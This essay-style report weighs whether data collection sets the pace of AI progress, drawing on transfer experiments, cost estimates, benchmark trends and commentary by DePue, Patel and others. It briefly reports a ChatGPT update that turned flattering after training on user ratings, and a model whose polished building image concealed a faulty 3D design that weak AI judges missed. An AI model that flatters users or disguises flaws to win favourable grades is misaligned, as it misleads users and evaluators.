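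Some products collect a clearer signal. Cursor, which makes a code editor, suggests the next change while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In 2025 the company reported that reinforcement learning on these reactions had produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The customers' reactions served as labels, so nobody had to hire annotators.

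An accepted suggestion is still a proxy label, because programmers sometimes accept code that later fails. Banerjee and colleagues tested another proxy, Reddit votes, with a dataset that labels the comment with more votes as the better of two. All three models they trained on it became less helpful, probably because people also vote for jokes and for comments that happen to be visible. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more weight in training ChatGPT. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

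When people use a product, the company can learn outcomes that no existing model could supply, such as whether a repair worked or a customer paid. The company has to set up a way to collect these results, and it gets them only for cases in which people used the product. It also needs a product good enough for people to use.

### A contract, a drug and a theorem

All these methods can copy, select or recombine what people and models already know. Determining an outcome that nobody has observed takes a measurement, an accurate simulation or a proof.

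Much of the knowledge needed for contract review already exists. Lawyers know what a clause limiting liability looks like, and language models have been trained on many explanations and examples. A developer could now reasonably have a model do most of the labelling that lawyers and students did for CUAD, with lawyers writing the definitions and checking a sample. A law firm's partners may also know which clauses they always reject without having written it down. A model can't generate that knowledge, but a partner might be able to supply it in an hour. Even the partner doesn't know whether accepting a clause will turn out well for the client, and learning how often such clauses lead to losses requires records of what happened to many clients.

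Researchers developing a new drug often don't know whether a compound attaches to a particular protein. The general model OpenBind-0 seldom placed molecules correctly on the dengue and Zika proteins. If a developer used those predictions as labels, most would be wrong, and a second model trained on them would learn the errors. Active learning could reduce the number of experiments by choosing the most informative compounds, but a laboratory would still have to test them.

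Simulation can replace such measurements only if it is accurate enough. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from 4.9 million games against itself, with no human games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A computer can simulate Go perfectly because the rules are complete and simple. Simulations of a flexible protein in water rely on approximations, so chemists must check them against experiments before using them as labels. Even a perfect prediction of how a drug binds to a protein wouldn't show whether the drug is safe for patients.

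In mathematics, a model can produce new training examples by attempting proofs that nobody has written before and keeping those that a proof checker accepts. Checking takes seconds and requires no patients or laboratory, so almost the entire cost of each verified example is computing time. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which is why Lean's library of human-written proofs was so useful to start from. Someone also has to choose statements worth proving and translate them correctly into formal language.

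## Does data collection set the pace of AI progress?

The claim that data collection sets the pace of AI progress rests on four premises:

1. A model needs many examples from a domain to become competent in it.
2. Most domains lack such examples.
3. Making them is slow and expensive.
4. No substitute is good enough.

If all four are true, AI will advance one domain at a time, as fast as people can collect the examples.

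The AI researcher Will DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that the speed of automating the economy will be "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it". He calls the internet a one-time subsidy, because people spent decades filling it for other reasons. He estimates that it holds about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and expects developers to use them up soon. He says hard tasks for RL are running out too. He thinks pretraining and RL are already good enough to automate most office work, and that models would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if developers had as much accounting data as programming data.

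Dwarkesh Patel argues that experts must first supply examples in every field, because RL works only on tasks that a model sometimes solves. He points to advertisements from Mercor and Surge seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings, and says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Leandro von Werra, who wrote *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, sees no notable signs in the history of language models that they generalise to new kinds of task. He thinks their abilities are uneven because the data are uneven.

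The three disagree about what follows, but neither DePue nor Patel concludes that progress has to be slow. DePue thinks money can solve much of the problem. He puts spending on data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects more than $100 billion by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling it every year. He also expects private data to become a lasting advantage, making different companies' models less alike. Von Werra expects models to converge, because a rival can train on the answers of any model that a company sells access to. Patel blames the learning method, which needs far more examples than a person does. He doesn't think this will stop companies from automating common office tasks, because a company can afford inefficient training if it then uses the model in billions of sessions. He is more doubtful about automating jobs full of unfamiliar problems, and would bet on more demand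 for human software engineers in 2028 than now.

### Training on one domain and testing on another

If a model needs examples from each domain, training it on one should improve it little on the others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Domains Interact* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used RL to train separate copies, each on 5,000 problems from one domain (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles), then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

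| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on problems about liars and truth-tellers improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. But for the logic problems and the puzzles, training on other tasks helped far less than training on the task itself. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen plenty of mathematics in pretraining and very little of the other two, so RL on almost anything could bring out the mathematical ability it already had.

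Some of the apparent transfer isn't reasoning. The science test, GPQA, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model scored about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give an answer in the required form. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing. Only the copies trained on science or puzzles did better than chance.

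*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split with six domains and larger models. Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but they improved at logic, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output mainly after training on examples of those tasks. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains helped mostly on the easier tests. One logic test used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model trained on all six domains scored 39.4, while three models of the same size that other groups had trained on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less.

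Other experiments found broader benefits. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a small model trained only on algorithmic tasks improved by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8%, although it stayed poor at the games.

Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often hurt coding. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the harder mathematics problems, the score on a difficult competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but a simple coding score fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Mixing the domains mostly avoided this. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored within about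 two points of the single-domain models in mathematics and beat them in science and logic.

Training also transfers unevenly for agents. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training in one environment usually helped in others. But training a 7-billion-weight model in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered its score in a simulated online shop from 28.59 to 10.25. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that agents perform much worse in environments unlike anything in pretraining. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that skills carry over better from environments that give the agent more information and require more planning.

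Surge AI, which sells training environments, built a simulated customer-support department with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in it raised a model's pass rate on new tasks in the same department from 25.37% to 36.76%. Scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Those benchmarks also tested the use of software tools, and one involved retail customers, so the result suggests that training transfers between similar office jobs. It provides little evidence on whether practice in customer support would help with tax law.

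Having many checkable problems may also do little to improve models at open-ended work. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests, with a model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But models trained only with an answer-checker soon stopped improving at open-ended replies, whatever problems they practised on.

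Anthropic makes the most striking claim of transfer. Its Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It outperformed most systems built specifically for robots. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says the improvement extends to tasks on which the model "has never explicitly been trained", and describes real robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with von Werra's view that models don't generalise. However, Anthropic ran the benchmark itself, and nobody outside the company can check how much related material was in the training data.

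So the first premise is too strong if it means that every domain needs its own expert-written tasks. It is more plausible if examples from pretraining count, because the skills that improved without direct practice in these experiments were mostly ones that the pretraining data probably covered.

### Scores that rise together

AI labs' announcements usually show a new model improving on many benchmarks at once, which seems to contradict the idea that AI progresses one domain at a time. Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

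Benchmark scores agree partly because the models being compared differ in age. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on nearly any test, so a benchmark that covers many years of models will correlate with others even if the skills they test have little in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the rest. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

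A statistical analysis of the scores slightly supported the contingent explanation. One general factor accounted for about half of the variation between models. A second, much weaker factor separated models that were good at acting as agents from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores on this second factor, and OpenAI's models had the five lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The second factor was only borderline significant, and the analysis covers models up to GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

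### What it would cost to cover the economy

The second premise, that most domains lack examples, is true of public examples, but many companies have private records. DePue suggests that laboratories license these records, buy whole companies for their data, and persuade important firms to stop deleting files. A reader of his essay replied that firms would be foolish to agree. A company that sells scarce and valuable records to a laboratory gives away its advantage, and some publishers already regret the deals they made with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. Where laboratories can't buy records, or none exist, people would have to write new examples or record their work.

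A rough calculation suggests that this is affordable. The US government's job classification has about 900 occupations. If each needs 5,000 tasks and a task costs $1,000, the total is:

900 × 5,000 × $1,000 = $4.5 billion

That is less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The work needn't take long either, because separate teams can cover different occupations at the same time. At six hours per draft and a 60% pass rate, 5,000 accepted tasks for one occupation take 50,000 hours. A team of 200 experts working 20 hours a week would finish in about 12 weeks, plus eight for set-up. Covering all 900 occupations at once would take the same 20 weeks but require 180,000 experts, compared with the 100,000 or so who have joined Mercor.

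The $4.5 billion estimate is probably too low. By DePue's figure, the laboratories already pay suppliers more than that every year, so if it were enough, they should have nearly finished by now. Part of the reason they haven't is that much of the money goes on coding tasks and rival laboratories buy some of the same things. The table shows how the estimate changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Total cost |
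|---|---|
| Original estimate | $4.5 billion |
| Only a tenth of the tasks are needed, because skills carry over | $450 million |
| $2,500 per task, as for a highly paid doctor | $11 billion |
| 50,000 tasks per occupation | $45 billion |
| 20 specialities per occupation, with 5,000 tasks each | $90 billion |
| The three higher assumptions together | $2.25 trillion |

An occupation is a crude unit, since "lawyer" covers tax, immigration and mergers in dozens of legal systems. The job listings Patel describes are far narrower than occupations. If each occupation were split into twenty specialities, the total would be close to DePue's forecast for spending in 2030 alone.

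The figure of 5,000 tasks is also a guess. Mercor's 1,928 tasks raised a Qwen model's success rate by about 11 percentage points, to 27%. If gains stayed proportional to the number of tasks, 5,000 would bring the rate to about 45%, but gains usually shrink as data accumulate. A better model would start higher, but the last few per cent may be the most expensive to reach. DePue argues that they are also the most valuable, because a system that does all of a job is worth far more than one that does 99% of it.

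The $1,000 doesn't include the software environments or the computing. Mechanize estimated compute at $2,400 per task. At that rate, training on 4.5 million tasks would cost $10.8 billion, more than twice as much as writing them. Suppliers would also have trouble finding 180,000 experts at once without raising pay or lowering standards.

As with the mammograms, adding people can't shorten the wait for an outcome, such as whether a banker's recommendation made money over five years. Written tasks alone, however many, would not teach a robot to fix a pipe.

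The third premise is therefore weak for office work that experts can write and judge in a few hours, and strong where a dataset needs real outcomes, physical recordings or rare events. For cases in between, the cost depends heavily on how far skills carry over, which varies across the experiments on transfer.

### Models that build their own practice

The need to write 4.5 million tasks would slow AI progress less if models could write them. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes a system that uses an existing model, GLM-5.2, to build occupational tasks. A model with 35 billion weights trained on these tasks beat all others of similar size on GDPval and two other tests of professional work. It also beat a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

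*AgentMercury* (2026) describes a system that builds whole business environments. Small Qwen models trained in these environments improved in seven of eight areas of business work that their training didn't cover. This weakens the fourth premise and the first, since nobody wrote the training tasks by hand or designed them around the tests.

Both projects improved fairly small models. GLM-5.2 was probably better at office work than the 35-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain probably came from copying a stronger model, which a leading laboratory can't do.

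More sample-efficient learning would reduce the need for tasks of any kind. Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on this in recent years. He says the laboratories plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem. There are early signs of this automation. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, the evaluation group METR found, with many uncertainties, that internal models roughly double the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This doesn't show that any of the extra research went into sample efficiency.

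DePue argues that even a perfectly efficient learner couldn't learn from data that don't exist, and that much of what people know at work has never been written down. The information does have to come from somewhere, but a new employee learns a company's unwritten rules in a few weeks by asking and making mistakes. The reader who replied to DePue proposed the same for AI, with models that keep learning inside a customer's business and send nothing back to the laboratory. If developers can build such models, nobody will have to collect the unwritten rules in advance. Each company would still have to teach its own copy, but that would take far less time than assembling thousands of examples.

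### Would better tasks speed up the trend?

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argues against expecting a supply of good tasks to produce a sudden jump in AI progress. He says better RL environments had already been driving progress for a year, so the existing trend included their effect. He was replying to some people who were saying in September 2025 that laboratories had so far used poor environments, and that progress would leap ahead once they bought good ones.

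In his view, a steady trend consists of many separate advances. Each feels exceptional to the people working on it, and the trend would have slowed if they had stopped coming. He counts perhaps two advances in the past 20 years or so that clearly broke the trend: deep learning at scale, beginning with AlexNet, and possibly large-scale pretraining of text models. At that rate, such advances could come about once a decade.

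Greenblatt considered several objections, including that laboratories had only just begun to take environments seriously. He answered that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. Another objection was that AI might soon build good environments by itself and start a feedback loop of improvement. He expected this to happen gradually, because models would help people make mediocre environments long before they could make excellent ones alone, and he guessed that mostly autonomous construction was about three years away. *WorkGenesis* and *AgentMercury* suggest that some autonomous construction arrived sooner, at least for training small models. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought laboratories typically need about two years to turn a new idea into a well-made leading model, which would put good RL in 2026 or 2027.

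Greenblatt does think data matter. He calculated that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. He expected companies to keep spending around a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they have an established way of buying more chips but can't expand the production of good environments as quickly. That partly supports the third premise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also suggests that better and more varied tasks account for much of the progress in RL methods since OpenAI's o1.

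The record since then fits his prediction fairly well. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines 41 benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives about 169 for GPT-6 Astra and about 174 for Fable 5.2, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. The index rose by about 18 points a year before GPT-5 and about 19 a year after it, with no jump comparable to the tripling of Mercor's sales during 2026.

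Data could still be important. If each further gain requires several times as much data as the last, we would expect steady progress when spending on data multiplies every year. The index would then slow down if spending on either data or compute stopped growing, so the trend can't show which of the two sets the pace.

### The short lag of open models

Patel offers indirect evidence that data matter most. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that a competitor can copy data by collecting a closed model's answers, but can't see the model's design details or the tricks used to train it. If those hidden methods were driving progress, he argues, open models would take longer to catch up.

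Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes other ways to catch up. Methods leak as researchers change jobs, talk and work backwards from what a company publishes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of o1. The gap in computing power also seems to have stayed fairly constant, which alone could keep the lag constant.

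Training on a stronger model's answers appears to help a great deal. The newsletter estimates that it can make a laboratory's compute go several times further. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and according to the newsletter, copying probably doesn't make up for the whole difference. Both companies also spent much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if copying gave them everything they needed.

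Even if copied answers explained the entire lag, Patel's conclusion wouldn't follow. A closed model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its size, its training method and millions of attempts at each kind of task. A rival that copies those answers benefits from all of this, whether or not expert-written data were the main cause of the model's quality. The short lag shows that rivals can copy results cheaply, as von Werra argues, but not how the first company achieved them.

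Anthropic says it has strengthened Fable 5.2's defences against such copying (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). If the defences work and the lag grows, copying was probably important in limiting it. Convergence would then give way to the divergence DePue expects.

### Results on paid work

Professional work is a harder test than most benchmarks because it is varied and mostly private. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A project counts as automated if evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

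| Date | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | – | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and Hinchcliffe relays the third from Anthropic. People evaluate the work because AI judges gave some models scores two to three times too high. One model produced an attractive picture of a building that hid a faulty 3D design, and an AI judge that couldn't use the design software was unlikely to detect the fault.

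A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, across many kinds of work, is hard to reconcile with slow progress in one domain after another. It could have come from fast data collection in many domains at once, but we can't tell from this result because the public doesn't know how many design or animation tasks Anthropic bought during that year. The benchmark also excludes physical labour, work with clients and anything that takes a long time to evaluate, where data should be hardest to get.

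Scores on GDPval have kept improving too, though those on recent versions aren't comparable with the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that in June 2026, Fable 5 was rated 1,932 and Opus 4.8 was rated 1,890 on a version run by Artificial Analysis. On the usual chess-style scale, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 56% of the time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, which has longer assignments.

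The table compares two positions: that each domain needs its own data, and that one general ability drives progress in all of them.

| Observation | Each domain needs its own data | One general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Only training on logic taught the logic problems | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Claude was strong at agent work but not at advanced mathematics | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Laboratories spend billions on specialised tasks | Expected | Possible, if the tasks also build general skills |
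| Training on logic improved mathematics | Possible, if pretraining had covered mathematics | Expected |
| Scores on different benchmarks rise together | Possible, if laboratories buy data for everything | Expected |
| Fable 5.2 improved on robot tasks it hadn't trained on | Hard to explain, unless it had seen similar ones | Expected |
| Open models trail by a few months | Possible | Possible |

Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an unusual skill that no laboratory has trained for and see whether it improves along with models' other skills. Such a skill is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what the laboratories have trained for. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract attention, so laboratories may start collecting data for them.

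### Ability and use

DePue writes about the speed of automating the economy, which depends on more than what models can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two at the top of the capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

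An employer can use a model that does two thirds of a task well, but somebody has to find and fix the rest. Hong and colleagues say benchmarks overstate usefulness partly because test makers favour work that is easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the test. Real jobs also require workers to gather context, much of which is the private knowledge DePue refers to. Missing data could therefore delay companies' use of AI even while its general ability improves quickly.

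Price is a separate obstacle, and it is falling fast for software. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance drops by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Most of this fall comes from smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips, which don't require new datasets.

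DePue thinks the automation of physical work is about three years behind that of office work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. More recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as folding shirts, could make robots more capable but wouldn't make them much cheaper.
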